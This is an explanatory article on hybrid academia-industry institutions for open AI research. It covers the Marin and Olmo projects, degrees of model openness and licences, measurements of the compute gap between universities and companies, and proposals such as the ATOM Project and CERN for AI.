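# Hybrid academia-industry institutions for open AI research

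## What a hybrid research institution is, and what "open" means

A hybrid academia-industry institution is a research body that publishes like a university and trains AI models with engineers and computing power on a company's scale. Almost no university can now afford to build a large model, and the companies that can afford it keep much of what they learn private. Marin, a language-model project that David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford University in 2024, is one current attempt to address this problem. Its full-time engineers now work for a nonprofit, Open Athena, and its largest model trains on computing power that a private foundation donated, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). People in the field call computing power "compute" and measure it in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations.

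### Who does AI research, and what they are short of

Members of a university laboratory are free to pick their own questions and publish the answers. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, makes this case for universities in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), saying that academics can commit to a problem for longer than a product cycle and can work on questions that will never earn money. But they lack chips and engineers. Jesse Rusak, a software engineer who left Microsoft hoping to help climate researchers, told Bushwick (2026), in *Meet our team*, that the university groups he approached were short of funds and of GPUs, the processors that do most AI training. He also said that their institutions did not value software engineering, and that in most of them he would have been the only engineer. This is one person's experience, published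 on his new employer's blog, but it shows that money for chips would not fix the whole problem.

Company laboratories have the chips, engineers and data, but their researchers can publish only what the company allows, and companies have good reasons to restrict publication. Liang told Air Street Press in 2024 that competition makes firms unwilling to discuss their data or model design, and that fear of lawsuits over training data makes them even less willing.

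A nonprofit laboratory can employ engineers and give away everything it makes, because it has no product to protect. Without revenue from a product, it depends on grants and gifts for its compute. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes the Olmo models, draws on a $152 million package from the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia, which Wells describes in *NVIDIA, National Science Foundation Support Ai2 Development of Open AI Models*.

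In a research consortium, separate organisations pool what they already have. BigScience, which built the language model BLOOM, brought together over 1,000 researchers in more than 30 working groups (Solaiman 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). Companies form consortia too, such as the coalition of eight AI firms that Nvidia announced in March 2026 to help develop an open model on Nvidia's cloud (NVIDIA 2026). A consortium gets a wide range of skills cheaply, but its researchers still answer to their own employers, and it may break up when the project ends.

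A hybrid institution publishes its research and gives it time, as a university does, but has a company's engineering teams and large training runs. It is often legally a nonprofit, and some hybrids let outsiders take part, as a consortium would. Tim O'Donnell, a biologist by training who works at Open Athena, described it in another interview in Bushwick's *Meet our team* series (2026) as "a third space between academia and industry", with resources that an academic lab can hardly get and without the "firewall" around company research. His colleague Gonzalo Benegas told Bushwick that Open Athena can share results faster than a university because its researchers don't have to wait for peer review. Peer review also catches mistakes, so results shared without it may contain more errors. The category has no sharp boundary. Ai2 is legally a nonprofit, but it also counts as a hybrid because many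 of its researchers hold posts at the University of Washington and it trains models on a thousand chips at a time.

### From raw text to a released model

A language model is a network of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are adjusted during training. Few developers publish what each stage of the work costs, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for an Ai2 model with 32 billion parameters, which makes it a good worked example.

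The Olmo team began by collecting web pages, computer code and academic PDFs. They removed duplicates and ended up with a pool of about 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They then mixed a training set of about 6 trillion tokens from this pool.

Pretraining comes next and takes the longest. The computers feed the text through the model and repeatedly adjust its weights so that it gets better at predicting each next token. The main phase ran for about nine and a half days on 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips and then for 35 days on 1,024. Two short phases followed, one on selected material such as mathematics and code and one on long documents, bringing the total to about 47 days. To compare runs on different chips, researchers count single arithmetic operations, called FLOP. A common rule of thumb estimates six operations per parameter per token, or roughly 10^24 FLOP for this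 run.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions until it is post-trained. The Olmo team post-trained its model first on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training reinforces those that score highly. This took about nine days, many of them spent repeating runs with different settings, because engineers have little theory to help them choose the settings.

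At $2 per chip-hour, the 56 days cost $2.75 million. That figure covers one run of a recipe the team had already worked out on smaller models, and it excludes salaries and most of the research.

Compute is scarcest in pretraining, and the amount needed depends heavily on model size. Pretraining the smallest model in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, released on 30 November 2026, takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs. The largest model in that family, with 2.7 billion parameters, takes a week on sixteen such machines. A well-equipped department could pretrain the smallest model but not Marin's current one, which has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for any given token, and is scheduled to train on 18 trillion tokens over about three months.

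Post-training needs fewer chips, but Feuer (2026) writes in *Post-Training in the Open* that the public software for reinforcement learning is immature and that good public data for it hardly exists. Other new laboratories buy private datasets and hire large engineering teams. Marin did neither, and Feuer puts its latest post-trained model, Snowball, nine to fifteen months behind the best downloadable models of similar size.

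The last step is release, when the developer decides what outsiders get.

### Degrees of openness

Solaiman, then at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, sorted release options into six levels. A system can be fully closed, with nothing available outside the developer. It can be released in stages, as OpenAI did with its GPT-2 model, which came out in four sizes over nine months. At the next two levels, the system runs on the developer's servers, and people use it either through a simple chat or web page or through a programming interface (an API), which gives researchers somewhat more to work with. At the last two, it can be downloadable or fully open, with every component public, including the training data. More openness makes outside research and auditing easier but misuse harder to control.

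A coarser scale is enough for most current debates. It starts with closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable models, which outsiders can use only through the owner's service. A researcher can send Claude questions and score the replies, but cannot examine the weights or count on the same model being available next month. In 2026, according to Stanford HAI's article, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, which would have stopped any outside experiments running on them.

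An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whatever else the developer withholds. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is among the most capable. Researchers with the necessary hardware can keep a fixed copy, examine what happens inside the network as it produces an answer, and train it further. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill the memory of about eighteen H100 GPUs. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues that releasing a model makes it available, but access also depends on people's resources and on how usable and useful the model is to them.

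Moonshot has not released K3's training data, which is a serious gap for science. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memorization. Liang cited a survey of 30 language models in which only nine came with enough information to judge whether this had happened. Ettinger and colleagues describe how the same problem affected research on reinforcement learning with open-weight models. When the undisclosed training data already contained the test, rewards unrelated to correctness could raise scores as much as rewards for correct answers. Nobody can rule this out for a model without seeing its training data. Landay describes open weights as "open distribution" rather than "an open model."

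A fully open model comes with its weights, its code, and either its training data or an account of the data that outsiders can audit. The newest example is the Olmicro family, for which Ai2 released the data, the code and 1,707 checkpoints (copies of the models saved during training). Researchers can use the checkpoints to find when a model first manages some task, restart training from just before that point, and change one thing. With Olmo 3, they can trace a piece of the model's reasoning back to the text it trained on. But they cannot use a model of 2.7 billion parameters to study behaviour that appears only in much larger ones, which is the main weakness of fully open models at present. Other releases are only partly open. Nvidia, for example, publishes much of the data behind its Nemotron models but not all, as Lambert (2026) notes in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard.

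Open development goes further because the team publishes its whole research process as it happens, including failures, and lets outsiders take part. Marin describes itself as an "open lab" of this kind. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) links to public pages with the 535-billion-parameter model's design, its data and a forecast of its final prediction error, which the team extrapolated from runs 300 times smaller. Outsiders could follow the run, due to finish pretraining on 1 December 2026, and raise objections early enough to affect it. They could also check the result against the original forecast, since the team could not quietly revise it. They could not repeat the run without a comparable stock of chips. Solaiman's scale has no separate level for open development because it ranks what a developer releases, with little regard to when.

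### Two standards, and a disagreement about data

The word "open" carries prestige, so people have tried to define it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, has published one for open-source AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make this possible, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

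The definition requires a data recipe but not the data itself. An article on the site All Things Open explains that requiring developers to publish their data could push them into breaking copyright law, and would rule out any open model trained on private material such as medical records. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided even the recipe.

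The Linux Foundation's standard has a stricter top class. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components of a model and sorts releases into three classes. Class III, "Open Model", requires the design, the final weights and basic documentation. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and testing the model. Class I, "Open Science", adds a full research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them and checkpoints saved during training. The framework separates completeness (how many of the components are available) from openness (whether the licences let people use them freely), and a release needs both. For example, Solaiman counts BLOOM as fully open, but White and colleagues call it only "source-available" because its licence restricts what people may do with it.

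Stanford HAI says it holds to Class I, yet it would accept thorough documentation in place of the data, which is closer to the Open Source Initiative's position. A description of the data may be enough to rebuild something similar, but searching for a leaked test question or tracing an answer to its source requires the data itself. Those uses are among the best reasons for wanting a fully open model.

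### Licences

A licence sets what people may do with the files. Lambert, who helped build Olmo, divides current licences into two groups. Permissive licences, such as MIT (DeepSeek's models) and Apache 2.0 (many of Alibaba's Qwen models), let anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the licence notice. Custom licences add conditions. Kimi K3's licence requires firms to make a separate agreement if they sell access to the model above a $20 million threshold. Others forbid certain uses or require derived products to carry a brand name. Most of these conditions are aimed at businesses, but White and colleagues note that some developers forbid using a model's output to train another model, which can restrict researchers.

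It is uncertain how far any of this would hold up in court. Software licences cover code, and weights are closer to data. Michael Dolan, a lawyer at the Linux Foundation, told TechTarget that he sees no copyrightable work in a file of weights (*A legal minefield*). The foundation has responded with OpenMDW, a single permissive licence for weights, code, data and documents. The foundation reports that Nvidia has adopted it for several model families.

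Whether hybrid institutions are a good idea depends on whether they can stay close enough to the frontier (the most capable models of the day) for their science to matter while relying on others' money and chips, and whether their releases make AI safer. Liang thinks openness is essential to safety. But nobody can recall weights once they are released, and people who have them can try to train away the safeguards, so the effect on safety depends on how much more harm people could do with a release than without it.

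## Measurements of the gap between universities and companies

Until 2014, universities produced more notable machine-learning models each year than companies did. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) counts 51 from industry and 15 from universities in 2023. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 87 from industry, one from a university, five from joint projects and two from other organisations.

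These counts depend on what the research group Epoch AI judges to be notable. Epoch compiles the Index's list by hand, picking models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or drew many citations. Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census. Epoch also keeps adding older models, so figures from different editions are not exactly comparable, though revisions are unlikely to explain a fall from 15 to one. Universities contributed to more than one of the 2025 models. The Index credits Tsinghua University with four and the University of Illinois with three, presumably because they worked with companies. The list shows who can build notable models but does not measure who does good science. A discovery about how models work would appear on it only if it came with a notable model.

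### Chips

In the same week of 2024, Princeton University announced that it would buy 300 H100 chips and Meta announced that it would buy 350,000. Harvard had bought 384 the year before, and the University of Texas at Austin planned to buy 600. Klyman and colleagues rank these universities among the best equipped in the world. The roughly thousandfold gap between Meta and Princeton overstates the difference in how many chips individual researchers can use, since Meta also needs chips to run its products, but that difference is still large. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which the typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

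Universities are also unequal among themselves. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of the users of the country's shared research computers and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. A new shared facility could therefore narrow the gap with companies without helping most universities.

### Do more chips bring more publications and citations?

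For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), Hao, Huang and colleagues used keywords to pick out 5,889 papers about foundation models (large pretrained models that people adapt to many tasks) from the 34,828 accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. They then used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to search each of these papers for the number and type of GPUs used.

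From this they derived two measures of compute, the number of GPUs and their combined speed in teraflops (trillions of operations per second). Speed is the better measure because a new chip can do the work of several old ones. Neither measure includes how long the chips ran, so a project that used four GPUs for a weekend counts the same as one that used them for a year.

The underlying data are limited, since only 16.5% of the papers gave a number of GPUs. To check the rest, the team surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers, recruiting them through university mailing lists and social media. Most were academics, and some worked in industry. They supplied a GPU count for 288 papers, while GPT-4o mini had found one in only 116. The team had both figures for 140 papers, and in 46% of those the authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported. Some said they had run experiments that were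 left out of the paper.

The median accepted paper used four GPUs. The mean was 46, because a few projects used far more. GPU counts correlated only modestly with citations. Teraflops correlated more strongly, but Hao and colleagues give no coefficients in their text, so it is hard to judge how much more strongly.

The evidence linking GPU access to paper acceptance is weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction reports that greater GPU access goes with higher acceptance rates at eight conferences, but only one of them, ICLR, publishes the papers it rejects. Rejected ICLR papers had used fewer GPUs on average than accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar. The paper's discussion section says that adding GPUs does not inherently raise impact, but its conclusion links greater GPU power to a better chance of publishing in top venues.

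Even a strong correlation would not show that the chips caused the success. A famous university has more chips, but it also has better-known professors and wider networks, as Hao and colleagues acknowledge. Success could also lead to more chips, since groups whose papers do well find it easier to raise money for them. A sample of finished papers also leaves out the projects that researchers never began because they lacked the compute. If scarcity mostly stops projects from starting, a study like this one will underestimate the harm.

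*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers papers from leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and its title states its main finding. Typical projects have grown only slightly. The share of papers reporting one or two GPUs fell from 49.5% to 35.9%, and in 2025 only 11.7% of the papers that gave a count used nine or more. Papers with company authors reported more computing capacity, even after adjustment for year, venue and topic. Hao and colleagues found no strong difference in hardware between academic and company papers, perhaps because they classified each paper by its senior author alone, which misses many collaborations. Both studies include only work that companies chose to publish. The largest company training runs seldom lead to a conference paper, so these samples probably understate how much compute companies use.

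### Which models scientists use

Researchers who cannot build a large model may still be able to use one. In *The Rapid Growth of AI Foundation Model Usage in Science*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) searched all the sciences for papers citing any of 1,942 foundation models released by 2024. The final sample is 522,248 papers according to the methods section, but 268,694 according to the main text. The team used a language model to classify each citation, based on the three sentences around it, as a mention of the model, use of the model as it was, or further training. They checked samples by hand and corrected for false positives. Simply counting citations would have overstated real use by 141%.

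Scientists' use of these models grew from 0.03% of publications in 2015 to 1.4% in 2024, but most of the models they used were small and old. Nearly half of the models scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than 100 million parameters, while almost three-quarters of the models developers built that year had a billion or more. The median new model was 26 times the size of the median adopted model, up from 1.8 times five years earlier. In most fields, the average model was three to six years old when the paper using it came out.

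Trišović and colleagues say a plausible explanation for the gap is that large models are too costly and technically demanding for many scientists. Part of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of model. About half of the models developers build are language models, which tend to be very large, but vision models account for 65% of scientific use. In chemistry, 65% of adoptions are of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes. A chemist who needs a protein's shape has little reason to switch to a language model just because it is bigger.

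The study also found that, among papers since 2020, a tenfold increase in model parameters was associated with 1.3 times as many citations and with publication in journals whose impact factor (a measure of how often their articles are cited) was 2.3 points higher. These regressions explain about 14% of the variation in citations and 5% of the variation in impact factor. The paper describes adjusting only for year of publication, but fields differ in how often they cite and in the models they need. Papers with larger models also had more authors, which may mean that their teams were better funded.

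The study compares scientists with model builders and does not separate universities from companies. It also misses much everyday use, because scientists rarely cite a chatbot that helped them fix code. Its result on openness is clearer. Since 2019, 92% of adoptions have been of open-weight models, so scientists depend heavily on what developers choose to release. But from 2020 to 2023, the use of closed models grew by 336% a year from a low base, while the use of open models grew by 20% a year.

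### Researchers, engineers and data

Klyman and colleagues put the average salary of an American computer science professor at $113,000 and the total pay of an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta at $335,000. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers professors in every branch of computer science and the second probably includes shares. At the top end, Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) mentions reports that Meta offered some researchers packages of $100 million or more.

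Despite these salaries, the share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada going to companies fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024, according to the education chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on an annual survey of computing departments. In 2011, new PhDs were about equally likely to enter universities and companies. Companies hired 280 of these graduates in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while the number going to universities rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI takes this as a challenge to the idea of a "brain drain". However, the figures cover only first jobs, so they would miss later departures from universities, whether after one year or ten.

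Engineers are harder to count. In the 2025 article, four of Stanford HAI's leaders argue that universities lack the mix of researchers and software engineers that large models require, but they give no figures. Hao and colleagues offer indirect evidence. In their survey, the median project had four contributors and lasted about four months, which is much too small an effort to train a large model. Only 1.5% of the papers they analysed presented a toolkit or other research software. This low share fits Rusak's complaint that universities do not value software engineering, although engineers may do a lot of useful work that never becomes a paper.

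Training data has also become harder to get. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that feed common training sets and found that, within a year, new restrictions on AI crawlers came to cover about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used public collection of web pages, and over 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Most of these restrictions are requests that a crawler can ignore, so the study measured what website owners wanted, not how much text developers lost. Companies can often pay for access where universities cannot. Feuer found at Marin that good public data for post-training hardly exists.

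### What companies no longer publish

For a long time universities could learn from company research even when they could not repeat it. Four leaders of Stanford HAI write that this is changing. They report that Google DeepMind has stopped publishing technical details of its leading models and now holds some papers back for six months, and that Meta has made deep cuts to FAIR, its fundamental research laboratory. Their institute wants more money for universities, and their article gives examples but does not count such cases.

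The AI Index counts notable models by whether their developers released the training code. The two groups were about equal in 2020. In 2025, developers withheld the code for 80 of the 95 models and released it as open source for four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts or training data sizes for several of their largest models.

The number of the 100 most-cited AI papers written by industry alone also fell, from 19 for 2022 to six for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index. Companies may be keeping their best work private, but classification may explain some of the drop. The Index counts papers written jointly by companies and universities in a separate category. Google contributed to seven of the top 100 papers of 2024, and since industry alone wrote only six, at least one of Google's must have been joint work. The ranking may also change as the newer papers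 collect citations.

### Post-training is becoming expensive too

Universities that could not afford pretraining have often worked on post-training, which used to be much cheaper. Lambert (2026) argued in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell on 20 November, that the complete post-training process at the frontier is now moving out of reach, as pretraining did around the start of 2023. He thinks the problem is solvable with enough money and commitment.

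To show the shift from pretraining to post-training, Lambert used an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their compute. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pretraining falls from 67% to 7% of the total, while post-training rises from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are forecasts. The total has also grown very quickly, so pretraining's smaller share does not mean it has become cheap.

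Much of the extra cost comes from reinforcement learning on long tasks. In one day of a Microsoft training run, the median attempt at a mathematics or science problem took seven minutes, while the median software-engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Other language models often have to grade the results, which uses more compute. Training has also grown more complicated. Some developers now train a specialist model for each subject, then train a single model to imitate them all.

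Lambert runs Trillium Labs, a new organisation working on open models, and so has an interest in persuading people that the work needs large sums. But he also told his audience that the open literature on post-training still has many gaps, which he sees as an opportunity for researchers. Huang (2026), in *Breaking the Resource Monopoly*, is more hopeful about small budgets. Her methods have models produce their own reasoning examples for training, sometimes with no outside data. This could let universities do useful post-training research, though it would not let them repeat what the largest companies do.

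### Does science suffer?

The claim that science suffers because universities have less compute needs its own evidence, and some of the evidence is against it. Academics wrote 68% of the AI papers published in 2024, excluding those with no known affiliation. According to the Index, academia also produced more of the 100 most-cited papers than any other sector in every year from 2021. Half of the foundation-model papers accepted at top conferences use four GPUs or fewer. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* points out that some computing research still needs only modest resources, and that academics working under constraints have often developed ideas that others later scaled up.

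Good data can also make up for some lack of model size. The Index reports that Olmo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks despite being nearly 90 times smaller, and attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. But Ai2 pretrained Olmo 3, the previous version, on as many as 1,024 H100s at once, more than Princeton, Harvard or Texas had bought. The result is therefore much more encouraging for hybrid institutions than for an ordinary computer science department.

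The case that the gap does harm is stronger for some kinds of research. Hao and colleagues found that pretraining was the only stage of work whose papers used significantly more GPUs, and only 13% of the papers they studied were about it. Nearly half were about running existing models. Academics may find that more interesting, but they may also be choosing questions they have enough compute to study. Some findings from small models also fail to hold for large ones. The conference COLM tells its reviewers to expect this and to accept promising small-scale work anyway, because few authors have the compute to test their ideas at full size. This is fair to authors, but if only companies can run the large experiments, the public may never see the results.

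A better test would be to give compute by lottery to equally promising applicants and compare what the winners and losers went on to study. Without such a test, the evidence supports the claim that lack of compute keeps most universities from studying how the largest models are made, but these studies do not show that it has made AI research as a whole worse.

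## The proposals and the case for and against them

Several groups have proposed organisations to do the large-scale research that most universities cannot. The American proposals aim mainly to give researchers better open models. The proposals for Europe and other middle-sized economies aim mainly for independence from American and Chinese suppliers, with openness as a secondary goal.

In August 2025 Lambert launched The ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models, an appeal for the United States to build leading open models again. Liang signed it, and so did Ali Farhadi as chief executive of Ai2. That October, four leaders of Stanford HAI called for a network of university research centres devoted to "team science", in which academics from many fields work alongside professional software engineers. In September 2026 the Open Forum for AI, a coalition led by Carnegie Mellon University,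 issued a statement asking for more investment in open models. The Open Source Initiative helped prepare the statement and endorses it in *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026). Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, is already spending money. *The Future Is Being Shaped Right Now* (Konwinski, 2025) announced his pledge of $100 million to the Laude Institute, a new funder of computer science research.

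In *Building CERN for AI*, from early 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, proposed a public institution modelled on the physics laboratory CERN that would study and build trustworthy general-purpose AI. In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) chose as their model the aircraft maker that European governments set up to compete with Boeing. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford memo co-written by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposed a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have AI researchers and computers of their own but too few to reach the frontier alone.

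| Proposal | How much compute | Who pays | Who decides | How open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ATOM Project | Several clusters of 10,000 or more H100-class chips | Companies, philanthropies and government | Several separate laboratories | Weights, data, code and checkpoints, ideally |
| Stanford HAI's centres | No figure | No funder named | The centres, sharing leadership | Open data and open models |
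| Open Forum for AI | No figure | Industry, academia and government | Not specified | Open-source and open-weight models |
| Laude Institute | No large cluster of its own | Konwinski, other donors and some public money | Its board and selection committee | Openly published research |
| CERN for AI | About €25 billion of data centres | EU, member countries and companies | Board of national representatives | Open at first, more restricted as risk grows |
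| Airbus for AI | 100,000 chip-hours to start, public supercomputers later | Member states and investors | Company managers | Not settled |
| Oxford blueprint | Members' pooled computers | Member states | Managers, under state oversight | Not settled; licensing assumed |

### How much compute

The ATOM Project estimates that a serious laboratory needs at least 10,000 chips. The leading open models of 2025 had from 100 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, and their developers needed spare chips to test new ideas during the main training run. Ai2 pretrained Olmo 3 on about 1,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate the Olmo team used, a 10,000-chip cluster would cost about $175 million a year before salaries. The ATOM Project warns against relying on the widely cited $5 million price of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, because that figure leaves out most of what it takes to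 develop such a model. The project's own estimate is also dated, because Kimi K3 is several times the size of most leading open models of 2025, and a laboratory trying to match it would probably need more than 10,000 of these chips.

CFG wants far more. It points out that the EU caps compute spending at €400 million for each "AI factory", a shared computing centre for start-ups and academics. That buys about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At the same price, the €25 billion CFG sets aside for data centres would buy roughly 300,000.

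Abecassis and colleagues projected from past trends that the most expensive training run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster would cost about $21 billion, up from $3 billion. They warn that the method has significant limitations, and other forecasts differ widely. Their figure for 2026 was $1.1 billion, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by then. The bridge powers start from a low base. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States together had the equivalent of about 79,000 H100s, while the United States had nearly 1.1 million. The memo's plan relies on five planned European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. American companies would supply most of those chips, so the partnership would still depend on the United States.

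Tan and colleagues propose starting with ten people from two laboratories, who would work for three months with 100,000 GPU-hours, at an estimated compute cost of about $150,000. This is roughly a tenth of the compute used in the main phase of Olmo 3's pretraining. The team would build a product on existing open models and find out whether anyone wanted it before governments paid for anything larger. This would test demand cheaply, but it would reveal little about whether the same partners could pretrain a frontier model together.

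### Who pays and who decides

CFG's institution would need €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, mostly from the EU and member governments. National representatives would therefore sit on its board and set its strategy, with advice from two independent expert panels. Companies could advise but would have no executive role, and managers would make the daily decisions.

The research would run on two tracks. On the first, a programme director would spend three months defending an idea before managers and outside experts. If they approved it, the director would have five to seven years to fund teams at universities and companies across Europe. CFG took this model from ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. On the second track, the institution would employ its own teams for work that is sensitive or needs the same people to work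 together for years, such as scaling up a large model. This in-house track comes close to a hybrid institution inside a much larger grant-giving agency. CFG would reserve at least a quarter of compute and staff spending for basic research, because it expects that spending would otherwise shift towards quick results.

Recruitment could be harder than raising the money. CFG recommends a legal form called a joint undertaking, partly because the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, used it and was operating ten months after it was proposed. Yet EU auditors reported that EuroHPC could recruit only 21 additional staff, for a total of 36. CFG thinks a new body could avoid this by paying competitive salaries and dropping the restrictive hiring rules that EuroHPC chose for itself. If it could not, it would have too few engineers to use all its chips.

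Tan and colleagues reject the research-consortium model, including the CERN proposals. They argue that a consortium has the wrong incentives for making a product, has little access to capital, and tends to end up with twenty research agendas competing for the same money. Their Public AI Company would pool pretraining, compute and marketing, and sell access through a single API. Each country's own organisation would adapt the models to local languages and run them. Governments could take shares in the company or promise to buy its services, but they would have no permanent national quotas. The company would close if it missed its milestones.

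They argue that the present approach fails, and cite the French company Mistral, whose chatbot had under 4% of the French market in 2025 while ChatGPT had about 80% of the world market. But those figures are just as discouraging for a new public company, and they matter less to a scientific institution, which can do useful work without winning consumers.

The American proposals deal less with control. The ATOM Project calls for several laboratories, each with a large cluster, so that they can learn from one another and the effort doesn't depend on any one of them. Chris Ré, a Stanford computer scientist, wants companies to pay for more of the basic research they benefit from. In *The Great American AI Race*, he argues for partnerships between companies and universities and distrusts central planning. His favourite example is the Arc Institute, which gives young faculty compute and other resources.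 Ré discloses that he has been involved in several of the companies and projects he mentions.

Konwinski chose a nonprofit with a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose) as its operating arm so that it could pay competitive salaries. Pay is a large part of the problem he wants to solve. Heath (2026) reports in *Fight to keep AI research open* that leading companies paid two to three times as much as universities a decade ago and now pay over ten times as much. The Laude Institute spreads its money among many researchers. It makes quick grants for early work. McKay reports in *Databricks Co-founder Launches Laude Institute, Stakes His Own $100 Million* that it will also give $3 million a year to a new laboratory at Berkeley. That would pay for about one training run like Olmo 3's each year.

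The Laude Institute's "Moonshots" programme gives eight teams $250,000 each and six months to develop a plan, after which they compete for $10 million over several years. *UCLA Computer Scientists, Mathematician Terence Tao Awarded Laude Moonshots Grant* (UCLA Samueli, 2026) describes one team, which is designing an AI system to work as a research partner for mathematicians. In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) compares the programme to a start-up accelerator and complains that its topics favour what industry wants. He also points out that the National Science Foundation has added $17.25 million, so an institute founded by a venture capitalist now helps to distribute public money. The complaint about control is fair however good the projects are, because a donor who sets the topics has a good deal of influence over the science.

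### How open the results would be

In the 2026 article from Stanford HAI, Landay gives three examples of research that open weights alone don't allow: studying how training data shapes a model's cultural assumptions, auditing how fairly the model represents different populations, and testing new architectures at the scale where new behaviour appears. He wants universities to build leading systems themselves and release everything needed to check them.

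The plans for middle powers promise less openness. CFG would release its early models openly. When models became too dangerous for open release, it would license the weights to approved firms, and for the most dangerous models it would keep the weights and sell only the service. Outside scientists would therefore not get access to the most capable models, which are the ones they most lack now. Abecassis and colleagues leave the choice to the founding members and assume, for illustration, that members will license the models. Tan and colleagues see open-source developers as allies but call open source "a mode of production, not a business model". An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) used the Airbus name for a more generous proposal, an international laboratory that would pretrain base models and make them freely available as infrastructure.

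A government can get secure access to a good model through a licence, but scientists need the data and checkpoints to learn why the model behaves as it does. Public funding therefore doesn't guarantee open science, and the multinational plans would produce a hybrid institution only if their founders chose to publish.

### The argument behind the proposals

The proposals that put open science first share an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

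1. Open science produced the main advances in AI.
2. The companies doing the largest experiments now withhold many of their results.
3. Some important questions can be answered only with models near the frontier that outsiders can fully inspect.
4. Universities cannot build such models, and companies are unlikely to release everything about theirs.
5. Therefore, the field needs a new kind of body that can build them and publish the results.

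There is good historical support for the value of openness. Stanford HAI's leaders mention the back-propagation algorithm, which researchers shared in the 1980s and which still underlies the training of neural networks, and public datasets such as ImageNet. Companies contributed too, as when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Ré notes that academic teams under Bengio and Stanford's Christopher Manning had already worked on attention, its central mechanism. Each side built on what the other had published. But closed laboratories also make advances, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it introduced its first reasoning model without publishing how it had trained it. This history is a good reason to want more publication, but it doesn't prove that progress stops without it or that universities have to do the work.

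Companies' secrecy is well documented. Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025) suggests it may even slow the companies down, because they can no longer learn as much from one another.

The case for a 10,000-chip laboratory depends most on the claim that researchers need models near the frontier. If smaller models were good enough, the natural response to company secrecy would be more grants for ordinary university groups. Of Landay's examples, only the work on new architectures clearly depends on scale. Studying cultural assumptions or fairness requires the training data, which Ai2 already releases for models of modest size.

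The ATOM Project offers a better example. Researchers did most of the recent work on reinforcement learning with checkable answers using Alibaba's Qwen models, because these performed well at mathematics and code. Alibaba had not released the training data, so nobody could rule out that it contained leaked test questions, a problem Ettinger and colleagues warn about. Researchers had to settle for a strong model that was not fully open, though a good, fully open model with 32 billion parameters would have met much of their need. The case for the largest clusters would be more convincing if supporters listed experiments that fail on a model of that size and work on a larger one.

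### Will open models always trail?

Lambert (2026), one of the best-known advocates of open models, thinks in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the best open models will most likely stay six to nine months behind the best closed ones. He suspects that public benchmarks make the gap look smaller than it is, because developers can tune their models to the benchmarks. Open developers have stayed close partly by training on the output of closed models, and he thinks this helps less now that so much training consists of reinforcement learning on a model's own answers.

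The gap in spending makes catching up harder. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* puts the expected 2026 capital spending of five American technology companies at over $700 billion, which no coalition of middle powers could match.

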